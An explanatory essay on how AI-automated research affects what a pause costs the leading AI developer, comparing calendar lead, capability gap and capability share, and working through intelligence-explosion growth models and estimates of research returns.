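# How automated AI research changes what a pause costs the leading developer

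## Background: automated AI research, leads and pauses

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. In 2026 these companies delegate a large and growing part of their own research to their models. This is called AI research automation, the use of AI systems to design, code, test and train new AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have said publicly that they would slow down or stop under certain conditions. In July, according to the US policy think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools to "pace" automated AI development.

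If AI makes research faster, a developer that stops for a month gives up more progress than it would have a few years ago. Some people conclude that the later the leading developer pauses, the more progress it loses, and that it will break a promise to pause unless the promise takes effect early.

### How developers build a frontier model

Work on a new model starts with ideas, most of them small, such as a different mix of training data or a way to waste less chip time. Researchers code an idea and test it on models much smaller than the one they plan to release. If it keeps helping as the test models get bigger, they add it to the core training run, which can take three months or more. Researchers must also write tests of the model's performance, build the infrastructure for trying ideas at scale, and catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026)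 notes that a failure at any of these points can hold up the whole process.

AI research divides roughly into two jobs, which Toner, Beers and colleagues describe in *When AI Builds AI* (2026). Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code, monitor experiments, fix what breaks and assemble datasets. AI has moved into the engineering first. According to *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase by May 2026, up from the low single digits in early 2025.

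Code is easy to count, but the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision is more informative. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeed at 79% of the checks on training runs but fail at about 75% of the harder coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

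People still choose what to work on. At OpenAI, researchers decide which results to pursue and whether to scale a system up, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the company's agents write. Anthropic tested its models on this kind of judgement, using 129 moments it had picked because one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Its best model proposed a better next step than the researcher's in 64% of them, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

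### Compute, algorithms and self-improvement

A model can improve because its developer used more computation, or "compute", to train it, or because the developer found better methods. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that yields more capability from the same amount of compute. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying the training compute by the gain from algorithmic progress. Suppose a company trains a new model on the same chips for the same number of days as the last one, but its methods now need only a quarter of the compute to reach a given result. The new run counts as four times the old one in effective compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a rate of one doubling in training efficiency every four and a half months. At that rate, the fourfold gain takes nine months.

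Experiment compute is the computation researchers use to test ideas, as distinct from the computation used to train or serve finished models. All these uses share the same chips, so a company that gives more computation to its paying customers has less for its researchers. This matters for automation because an AI system that produces ten times as many ideas is of limited use if there are only enough chips to test as many as before.

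Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems building better AI systems, which then build better ones. "Full" RSI needs no human contribution. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached full RSI and that reaching it was not inevitable. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

### The feedback loop

The idea of automated AI research predates the AI industry. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), I. J. Good, a British statistician and contemporary of Alan Turing, wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The version people quote today comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Connolly, Althaus and Skipper reprint this short deduction in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. Good defined an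 ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good added that the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

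In that passage, Good started from a machine already better than every human at everything, and he did not consider two rival builders. The argument about pauses starts much earlier, with AI that does some of the research, and it centers on competition between developers.

Chan and colleagues give the modern account of the loop. Chan's co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and the academic pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce. That workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

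OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced around 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, about one human working day. At that rate, the chips could produce 20 million researcher-days of work every day. Chan and colleagues allow a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. A frontier company today employs thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. It is also a poor measure of progress, since 20 million AI researchers may duplicate one another's work or have to wait for the same chips.

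Better software enlarges and improves this workforce. Gains in inference efficiency cut the computation needed to run a model of given ability, so the same chips can run more copies. Gains in training efficiency produce a more capable model for the same training budget, so each copy does better work. Either can happen within weeks of a discovery, whereas better hardware takes longer because it has to be manufactured, so most of the literature concentrates on software. The paper also lists four sources of friction: diminishing returns to research, limited compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time, such as training runs. It concludes that an explosion driven by software alone is consistent with the evidence, but that productivity gains so far have not reached the level needed to set one off.

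### Where researchers stand

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the fullest record of what researchers think about automating AI research. It draws on interviews with 25 people, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, from August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former researchers at frontier companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves.

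Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and found ten of the 25 participants through personal recommendations and contacts from an AI safety research training programme. People who worry about the subject were probably more likely to accept. So 20 out of 25 is good evidence that serious researchers hold the view, but it is a poor guide to how many do.

In 18 interviews, people worried that automated research would amplify every other risk from AI, and in 17 they worried that society would fail to keep up. Only six people raised the concern closest to the argument about pauses, that whoever automates AI research first could then accelerate "faster than anyone else can catch up".

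Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more likely to see large obstacles. Academics attributed this optimism to the companies' need to impress investors, and company researchers thought the academics were sceptical because they had not seen from inside how fast the work was moving. The scepticism has continued through a year of rapid progress. In 2026 Scientific American quoted Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, describing the big AI companies as jumping on a "hype train".

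### Kinds of pause

"Pause" covers several quite different acts, and they stop different things.

In a unilateral pause, one developer stops some of its work while others remain free to continue. The pause may cover only a small part of its research. After a security incident in July 2026, for example, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment, while other research continued. Anthropic believes that a pause by one company could happen immediately but would accomplish much less than a joint pause, because it would mainly change which developer leads.

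A conditional pause commitment is a published promise to stop or delay specified AI development if a stated, observable condition, called the trigger, is met. Publishing the promise doesn't itself stop any development, and its later effect depends on the trigger and on whether the company still wants to keep its word once the trigger is met. IFP's proposal for "pacing" has this form. Policymakers would set thresholds for the research activities most likely to pose severe risks. If a developer crossed one, incentives would push it to move chips and staff to safety research or to spreading the uses of existing AI. Research could still go much faster than it does today.

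In a coordinated pause, several developers stop on the same terms. If everyone at or near the frontier joins, the frontier stops moving. Anthropic says this would require the participation of well-resourced companies in several countries, a way for each to verify that the others have stopped, and agreement on what starts and ends the pause and who decides. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors and might forbid this one, as Felstead discusses in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). The categories can overlap. For example, Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same, which is a conditional statement about joining a coordinated pause.

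### The argument in numbered premises

The case that pausing gets steadily more expensive for the leader runs as follows.

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. Better models speed it up more.
3. The leader has the better models.
4. Rivals do not share the gain.
5. Rivals continue while the leader pauses.
6. Therefore each month the leader pauses costs it more than the last.

Premises 1 and 2 by themselves support a claim about lost progress. If a developer's research runs at three times its old pace, a one-month pause loses it the progress that used to take three months, even if it has no competitors. Premises 3 to 5 are needed to argue that lost progress also means a lost lead, which requires different evidence.

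The figures on code don't establish that AI speeds up AI research, because a researcher who gets a program in ten minutes instead of a day may wait just as long as before for the experiment to finish. At Anthropic, the bottleneck has moved to code review, because people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. Testing Premise 1 requires comparing how fast models improve now with how fast they improved before AI helped much. IFP found that, as of August 2026, the available benchmarks gave conflicting results on whether the rate had risen. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) treats at least some speed-up as plausible, but allows that compute bottlenecks and difficulty fitting AI into existing work could reduce it.

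Testing premise 2 requires comparing successive generations of models to see whether the boost keeps growing. Toner and colleagues describe four possible outcomes. The boost could compound until people are no longer involved in the research. Automation could spread but yield too little further improvement each round, so that capabilities level off. A few tasks that AI cannot do could limit the pace of everything else. Or research could keep creating new kinds of work for people, in which case it may go very fast with humans still central to it. Participants in the July 2025 workshop behind their report found it hard to name evidence that would show in advance whether progress will be fast or slow. When a model struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, for instance, one side could blame a lack of general intelligence and the other a lack of decent software tools.

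Whether the leader has the better models depends on how good the models used inside each company are at research in particular. Researchers often use these models before release, and public rankings leave them out. Outsiders have little information about them, which is one reason Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reporting.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which is also the easiest to doubt. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes, without endorsing, a strong version of the premise, in which any gap between the leader and the rest "could only grow over time" once AI does the research. Diffusion, the spread of a leader's methods and abilities to rivals, works against this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that followers can use the leader's models or steal them outright. Methods also get cheaper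 for everybody. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) puts the cost of reaching the performance of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, at $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later.

A leader could respond by keeping its best models to itself. In interviews by Field and colleagues, competitive advantage came up in 12 transcripts as a reason to do this, and the need for revenue came up in ten as a reason to release the models anyway. Testing the premise would require tracking how far followers lag over time and finding out how they keep up. A follower may be copying the leader or doing its own research, and the difference matters in a pause. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), diffusion shrinks as the gap narrows, so a follower catching up to a paused leader has less and less to copy and must close the rest of the gap through its own research.

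The claim that rivals would continue is a prediction about what companies and governments will decide, which growth models can't provide. Many in the industry take it for granted. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that progress may soon demand a slowdown and that no single company can afford to brake alone. Anthropic writes that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that this reasoning ignores many of the other effects a unilateral pause could have. Relevant evidence would be how rivals behave when a leader actually stops, including whether any of them slow down too. If they all stop under an agreement that holds, premise 5 is false, and the leader keeps its place but still gives up the progress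 it would have made.

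## How to measure what a month of pausing costs

Whether a pausing developer loses more of its lead each month than it did the month before depends on how the lead is measured.

### Three measures

Calendar lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. The capability gap is the difference between their capabilities at a given moment. One useful unit for it is the old-rate month, the amount of progress developers made per month before AI contributed much to research. Capability share is the leader's part of the two companies' combined effective compute, so a leader with 60 units against a follower's 40 has a share of 60%.

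A leader that wants to stop and do safety work will care most about calendar lead, because that is how long it can stop before a rival catches up. The capability gap matters more if the worry is something only a much stronger system can do to a weaker one, such as breaking through its cyber defences. Share suits a drawn-out struggle, because in the contest models that *Agreements Have a Clock* cites, each side's chance of winning depends on its effort relative to the other's.

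The size of the American lead over China in AI depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. MeriTalk (2026), reporting on a Stanford study, describes the performance gap as "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Both results could be right, because seven months of progress may add very little to a score, especially on a test where the best models already do well.

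People who think a small lead will be decisive also mean different things by that. Amadori and colleagues collect several of their statements. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because a few months might separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. His claim is about the gap in capability, which could widen even if the lead in months stayed the same. An Anthropic pitch deck, as TechCrunch reported it, predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This prediction is about the lead in time, and it needs more support than Aschenbrenner's claim.

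### When both developers climb the same curve

Suppose first that progress is constant. Leader and follower each gain one unit of capability a month, and the follower is three months behind. If the leader pauses for a month, it forgoes one unit, and its lead falls from three units to two, or from three months to two. The same pause a year later would set it back by the same amount, so on these assumptions there is no reason to hurry a pause or to put it off.

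Now let the speed of research depend on how capable the AI already is. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes this as

dA/dt = f(A)

where A is capability and f gives the rate of progress at each level. If better AI makes research faster, f rises with A. Whether it really does is a matter for evidence, so take it here as an assumption.

To find how long a developer takes to climb from one level to another, Ord adds up the time for every small step on the way. At a speed of f(A), a step of size dA takes dA/f(A), so the whole climb takes

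t = ∫ dA/f(A)

between the two levels. Ord uses this integral to ask whether capability could ever shoot up without limit, but it also settles what happens to a lead. The answer depends only on the two levels and the curve, and the date of the climb doesn't enter into it. If the leader took three months to get from the follower's present level to its own, the follower will take three months as well. By then the leader will have moved on, over a longer stretch because it is now faster, and the follower will cover that stretch in three months too. The follower stays three months behind for as long as both keep climbing.

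If both developers follow the same progress curve and the leader is three months ahead, a one-month pause cuts its lead to two months, whether research is running at its old speed or at ten times that speed. The argument that pausing sets the leader back by steadily more is therefore correct about the amount of progress lost, but the lead still shrinks by only one month for each month of pausing.

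It is easy to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could gain the power to take over the world even if AI progress sped up over years instead of overnight. The argument depended on the leading project keeping a lead of 0.3 to 3 years. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo retracted that step because it confused the two kinds of lead.

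The review describes hypothetical projects that discover ideas at a rate proportional to the number they already have. If no project shares its ideas, the leader's lead in ideas keeps growing while its lead in time stays fixed. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway slip road, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart.

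### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for any real company. Let A measure capability in months of progress at the old rate, starting from zero when AI begins to matter to research, and let the speed of research be 2<sup>A/12</sup>. Research runs at the old rate when A = 0, twice that rate when A = 12 and four times when A = 24. A leader that pauses for a month gives up about 1.03 months of old-rate progress at A = 0 and about 2.13 months at A = 12.

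A follower three months behind on the same curve would be at about 6.85 when the leader is at A = 12, a gap of 5.15. If the leader pauses for a month, the follower climbs to 8.40, which cuts the gap to 3.60 and the calendar lead from three months to two.

The gap was 1.55 units smaller after the pause than before it, but the leader gave up 2.13 units. Without the pause, the gap would have widened to 5.72 instead of shrinking to 3.60, a difference of 2.13 when calculated from the unrounded values. Anyone reporting how much lead a pause loses should say which comparison they mean, because the two figures diverge on an accelerating curve.

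To calculate capability share, suppose effective compute doubles every four units. A gap of 5.15 units then means the leader has about 2.4 times the follower's effective compute, or 71% of their combined total. The pause reduces this share to 65%. The same pause at A = 3.3, about three months after the start, reduces the share from 64% to 60%. So the leader loses more share, as well as more progress, from the later pause, but this pattern doesn't last.

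| Leader's capability when it pauses | Speed (old rate = 1) | Progress forgone | Capability gap, before and after | Calendar lead, before and after | Capability share, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 3.30 → 2.27 | 3 → 2 months | 64% → 60% |
| 12 | 2 | 2.13 | 5.15 → 3.60 | 3 → 2 months | 71% → 65% |
| 24 | 4 | 4.55 | 9.12 → 6.58 | 3 → 2 months | 83% → 76% |
| 36 | 8 | 10.74 | 15.06 → 11.33 | 3 → 2 months | 93% → 88% |

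The loss of share rises from about four percentage points to seven and then falls back to about five. By A = 48 it is only about two points, from 98% to 96%. Once the leader's share is close to 100%, even a large cut in the gap reduces it only slightly. If the follower's effective compute is a hundredth of the leader's and a pause doubles that to a fiftieth, the leader's share drops by only about one percentage point. A leader that cares about its share might therefore lose the least from a pause when the race is nearly even or almost won, and the most somewhere in between.

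The lower rows of the table only illustrate the shape of the result. Under this formula, capability becomes infinite a little over 17 months after A = 0, which would not happen in any real process.

The capability gap also grows back after a pause, which makes it an odd measure of the loss. After the pause at A = 12, the leader resumes with a two-month lead and keeps accelerating. In just under three months the gap is back to its pre-pause width of 5.15, and it keeps widening. The lost month of calendar lead, a third of the original, never comes back. A company that tracked only the gap would conclude that it had fully recovered from the pause by the following quarter.

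### Which measure to trust

The size of a capability gap also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which researchers usually rate in Elo points. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so progress that is linear in Elo is exponential in strength. If two programs improve while staying a fixed number of Elo points apart, the difference between their strengths keeps growing.

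AI capability in general has no agreed scale. If we number each level of capability by the month in which the leader passed it, the follower in the worked example stays three units behind forever. Old-rate months are easier to interpret, because they measure how long the lost work would once have taken, but the mathematics doesn't require them. Share has the same weakness, because it depends on how capability converts into effective compute. Calendar lead is the same on any scale, because it depends only on when each developer reaches the same level.

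That is a good reason to measure calendar lead, but it doesn't settle whether calendar lead is what matters. One reader of Kokotajlo's review asked whether the power to dominate rivals would depend on the lead in ideas instead, and Kokotajlo allowed that it might. The original argument already tended to support that view. In it, a thirty-year lead was probably too short for world domination through much of history but long enough during and after the industrial revolution, and the lead required shrinks in proportion as technology speeds up.

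If that is right, a three-month lead is worth more when research runs at four times its old speed, and the leader loses more with each month it pauses. The argument that pausing sets the leader back more as research speeds up then still holds on a shared curve, but it depends on a conjecture about what a lead allows a developer to do. Kokotajlo offered historical analogies for the conjecture and said that data confirming it had yet to be found. If the conjecture holds, a follower that overtook a paused leader could also threaten it with a lead of only a few weeks.

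### When a month costs less than a month of lead

The shared curve assumes that speed depends only on capability. But some inputs to research arrive over time, whatever a company's capability. New chips are delivered and other people keep making discoveries even while a company is paused. In his review, Kokotajlo considers a leader that produces only 10% of its new ideas in-house and takes the other 90% from public work. Because public work speeds up both the leader and its rival, the lead shrinks dramatically when measured in time, even though it grows slightly when measured in ideas.

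Growing compute also lets a leader recover some of the time it loses by pausing. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, installed compute doubles every six months, but the research capacity it supports doubles every twelve, because twice the chips yield less than twice the progress. A developer that pauses for a month therefore restarts at the same level of capability with about 6% more research capacity. If it devotes the same fraction of its chips to research as before, it passes each later level a little faster than it would have without the pause. Under the model's equation and these growth rates, the developer is only about half a month behind its original schedule a year after the pause.

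The follower's pace may also depend on the leader's progress. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using methods American researchers discovered, and this copying slows as the gap closes.

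*Agreements Have a Clock* gives a formula for this. It assumes that the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month and that copying closes a fixed fraction of what remains. A follower six months behind then catches up in twelve months if copying supplies about 80% of its progress at the start. At the pace both were making before the halt, the leader loses about 0.94 months of lead in the first month of the pause and only 0.22 in the twelfth. In this model, the leader loses less with each month of a single pause, contrary to the argument about rising costs.

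Because of this, how far the follower is behind can differ from how long the leader could pause before being caught. Epoch AI measures how far the follower is behind. Using that lag to estimate how long the leader could pause assumes the follower would keep up its pace alone. This is roughly right for a rival that does its own research, but the estimate is too short for one that mostly copies.

A gap can also stay the same while the time needed to close it shrinks. In the same model, if both sides pause for two years but keep installing chips, the gap does not change, but a follower that then broke the agreement could close it in under six months instead of twelve.

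### What would make the calendar lead grow

Compared with not pausing, a month's pause shortens the leader's lead by the time the follower will need to make the progress the leader would have made in that month. This assumes that the pause doesn't change the follower's own pace. If both developers move at the same pace through each level of capability, the leader loses a month. If published methods let the follower make the same progress in three weeks, the leader loses three weeks. The leader loses more than a month only if the follower is slower than the leader was at the same level of capability.

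A widening capability gap does not show that this is happening. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models the competition between two economic blocs entirely in terms of gaps. In its equation for AI quality, one coefficient determines how the current gap affects its own growth. If the coefficient is −0.14 a year and nothing else acts on the gap, the gap halves in about five years. If the coefficient is positive, the gap adds to its own growth, which Sytsma describes as an intelligence-explosion type of scenario.

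But two developers on the same accelerating curve would also produce a positive coefficient. The leader is further along the curve, so it moves faster, and for small gaps the difference in speed is proportional to the gap. The calendar lead would stay at three months throughout. Divergence in a model of this kind may therefore mean that the follower will never catch up, even if it isn't falling further behind in time.

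The calendar lead grows only if being ahead speeds up the leader's own progress through an advantage that the follower will still lack when it reaches the same capability. A better AI model is not enough, since the follower will have an equally good one three months later. Sytsma's model includes two possible sources of such an advantage, learning from wider deployment and reinvesting the income in more hardware.

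Suppose that, because of such a channel, the follower moves at 80% of the leader's speed at every level. It needs 1.25 months to cover what the leader covers in one, so the lead grows by about a week each month, from three months to six over a year. Whenever the leader pauses for a month, its lead ends up 1.25 months shorter than it would have been without the pause. That loss grows over time only if the follower becomes slower relative to the leader. If the follower dropped to half the leader's speed at some higher level, the loss from a month's pause there would be two months.

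## How to model AI that speeds up its own development

The feedback loop in AI research speeds up progress, but diminishing returns slow it down because researchers find the easy improvements first. Whether the leader would lose more from a month's pause next year than from one now depends largely on which effect is stronger.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, illustrates this with a toy model. A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce keeps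 doubling, but each doubling takes longer than the last, a pattern Eth and Davidson call a fizzle.

Suppose instead that the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and the total never exceeds eight months, however many doublings there are. This is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software, without new hardware.

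### The growth equation

The usual equation for this comes from a 1995 paper on economic growth by Charles Jones. Let A now stand for software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given set of chips can do, and let R stand for research effort. Then

growth rate of A = k · R<sup>λ</sup> · A<sup>−β</sup>

where k is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much researchers get in each other's way. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only about 52%, because some people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 29% unless effort rises to compensate.

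As long as people do the research, research effort R grows only as fast as companies hire. Software efficiency A grows at a steady rate only if the gain from extra effort exactly cancels the growing difficulty, which happens when A doubles λ/β times for every doubling of R. That ratio is r, the returns to research. Under steady growth, cumulative effort doubles as often as current effort, so r is also the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort.

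Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, effort no longer depends on hiring. The chips can run a number of AI researchers proportional to A, so A takes the place of R in the equation:

growth rate of A ∝ A<sup>λ</sup> · A<sup>−β</sup> = A<sup>λ−β</sup>

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and every improvement makes the next one come faster. If λ is smaller, r is below 1 and growth slows. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month.

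| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings | Doublings lost in a one-month pause after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% | 7.5 months | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 10 months | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 107% | 13.9 months | 0.5 |

### What r means for a leader that pauses

Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in early 2025. If that is the old rate, one doubling equals six old-rate months of software progress. A leader that paused for the first month after full automation would lose six old-rate months of progress in all three cases. If it took the one-month pause after ten doublings instead, it would lose about 12 old-rate months with r at 1.2, and about three with r at 0.8. So once AI does all the research, the progress lost to a pause of a given length keeps rising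 only if r is above 1. If r is below 1, the speed-up fades, so a later pause loses less progress.

The speed-up may fade slowly, though. In the bottom row of the table, research takes about six years to fall back to its old speed. In Eth and Davidson's example with r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so progress returns to its old speed in a little over a year. The difference comes mostly from λ, because they assume for simplicity that researchers never get in each other's way. That assumption makes growth speed up or slow down faster. A leader can tell from r whether it will lose more or less by pausing later, but not how quickly that loss will change.

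A fizzle can also start very fast. In another of their examples, r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. The first year then produces about five years' worth of progress at the 2025 rate, the second year about one and a half, and the third about one. A developer that paused for a month in the first year would lose five months of progress on average. In the third year it would lose about one month, no more than before automation.

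Eth and Davidson warn that a pause that only stopped hardware growth at the moment of full automation wouldn't stop progress, even in a fizzle. Better software alone could still add roughly a year's worth of progress at the recent pace, at a point when AI was already good enough to run its own research.

The middle row, where r is exactly 1, seems unlikely to occur by chance. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep progress close to that case by putting up barriers when AI seems to be moving too fast and removing them when it seems slow. Many countries did something similar with COVID restrictions.

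### Estimating r

Nobody has observed fully automated research, so estimates of r come from research done by people. They divide the number of times software efficiency doubled in a field by the number of times research effort doubled. Eth and Davidson rely most on an Epoch AI study of image recognition from 2012 to 2022, which measured effort by counting the people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI also studied fields that have less in common with today's frontier models, and its central estimates there were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

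Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures leave out. The studies mostly measured how efficiently developers could train a model to a given standard. They missed gains from better prompting and fine-tuning, as well as abilities that no earlier model had. Each omission might double r, so Eth and Davidson's best guess is about 1 to 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware, because the historical gains came while researchers were getting more computing power every year. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming fixed hardware and no deliberate attempt to slow things down.

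The adjustments are as large as the estimate itself. Even without them, the image recognition data would allow a fizzle, and the final range for r runs from well below 1 to well above it. More recent work suggests an explosion is more likely. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 across three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing at ten times its present pace within about a year and a half. A month's pause would then mean losing ten months of progress at today's rate.

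Better data from companies could narrow the range. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs, which include chips as well as people. Published estimates of efficiency growth vary widely, from threefold a year for the first and longest stage of training to tenfold a year for the whole process. If research inputs tripled every year, r would be 1 under the lower estimate and 2.1 under the higher one. No public data exist on one of the inputs, the computing power companies use to run AI researchers.

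The value of r must also eventually fall towards zero, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, however good the software. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion is more likely if companies automate research soon, while there is plenty left to improve.

### How fast and how large an explosion could be

A leader can't tell how much progress is at stake just from knowing that r is above 1. That also depends on how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Eth and Davidson roughly guess that full automation would shorten the doubling time from six months to one or two.

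Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated many combinations of these unknowns. They estimated about a 60% chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into one. In the milder case, a leader that paused for a month would lose, on average, at least three months of progress at the recent rate.

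The limit on software is the weakest part of the estimate. The paper based it on interviews in which people guessed how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain. In the online discussion of the paper, one of its authors accepted that the real uncertainty was far wider than the simulation allowed, and that a wider range would raise the estimated probability of very dramatic explosions.

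### How long each round takes

Taken literally, the growth equation with r above 1 predicts infinite efficiency within a finite time, about 15 months if r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes one month. Nobody in the field expects this, but the prediction makes the leading developer's loss from a pause seem bound to grow without limit. Ord shows that this result depends on two assumptions that may well be wrong.

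One is the form of the equation, in which growth depends on a power of A. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which would be 1.1 in the top row of the table. Both versions have their threshold at 1.) If progress instead followed

dA/dt = A · log(A)

it would be faster than exponential and would keep accelerating, but it would never reach infinity. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew.

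The other assumption is that improvements feed back instantly. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a model before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time. If it has a minimum, however short, only a finite number of rounds fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so efficiency cannot become infinite by any given date. For that to happen, the rounds must get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. Rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on would meet this condition because their total never exceeds two years, but rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on would not, because their total grows without limit.

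Eth and Davidson had considered the case where each training run is shorter than the last. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. Ord replies that training times would eventually stop falling. Some feedback loops, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around itself, take only seconds, but they improve a small part of the system and soon stop producing gains.

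Ord thinks it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. Progress starts at the pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over, each round of improvement gets shorter and growth accelerates. When rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles at a constant but much higher rate, and it finally slows as the software nears its limits. If Ord is right, the progress a developer loses by pausing for a month would rise only during the accelerating phase, then stay high and level for a while before falling.

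A leader would have trouble telling which part it was in. Ord points out that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how growth behaves at capability levels nobody has reached. An r above 1 this year is weak evidence that acceleration will continue. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times.

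### When AI does only some of the research

The equation for A assumed that AI does all the research, which it doesn't yet do. Suppose instead that research consists of many tasks, all necessary, and that AI does some of them without using any human time, so people can concentrate on the rest. Eth and Davidson note that if AI does 95% of the tasks, the remaining 5% get 20 times as much human effort as before. Automating the first half of the tasks doubles the effort on the others, and so does going from 90% to 95%, so most of the speed-up comes late in the process of automation. With λ at 0.6, a twentyfold increase in effort would make software improve about six times as fast.

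The leading developer's losses from a pause could rise steeply as companies approach full automation, even if r is below 1. The value of r determines what happens after full automation.

Treating software efficiency as a single number also works poorly when AI can automate only part of the research. If an AI can't do a task, running twice as many copies of it won't help, and the company needs a more capable one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the standard models, including Forethought's, don't clearly separate efficiency from capability, and it models research as a set of tasks instead. It compares this to work by Cunningham and Shetty in which AI picks apples up to a certain height. A more efficient AI picks the low apples sooner, but it has to become more capable to reach higher ones.

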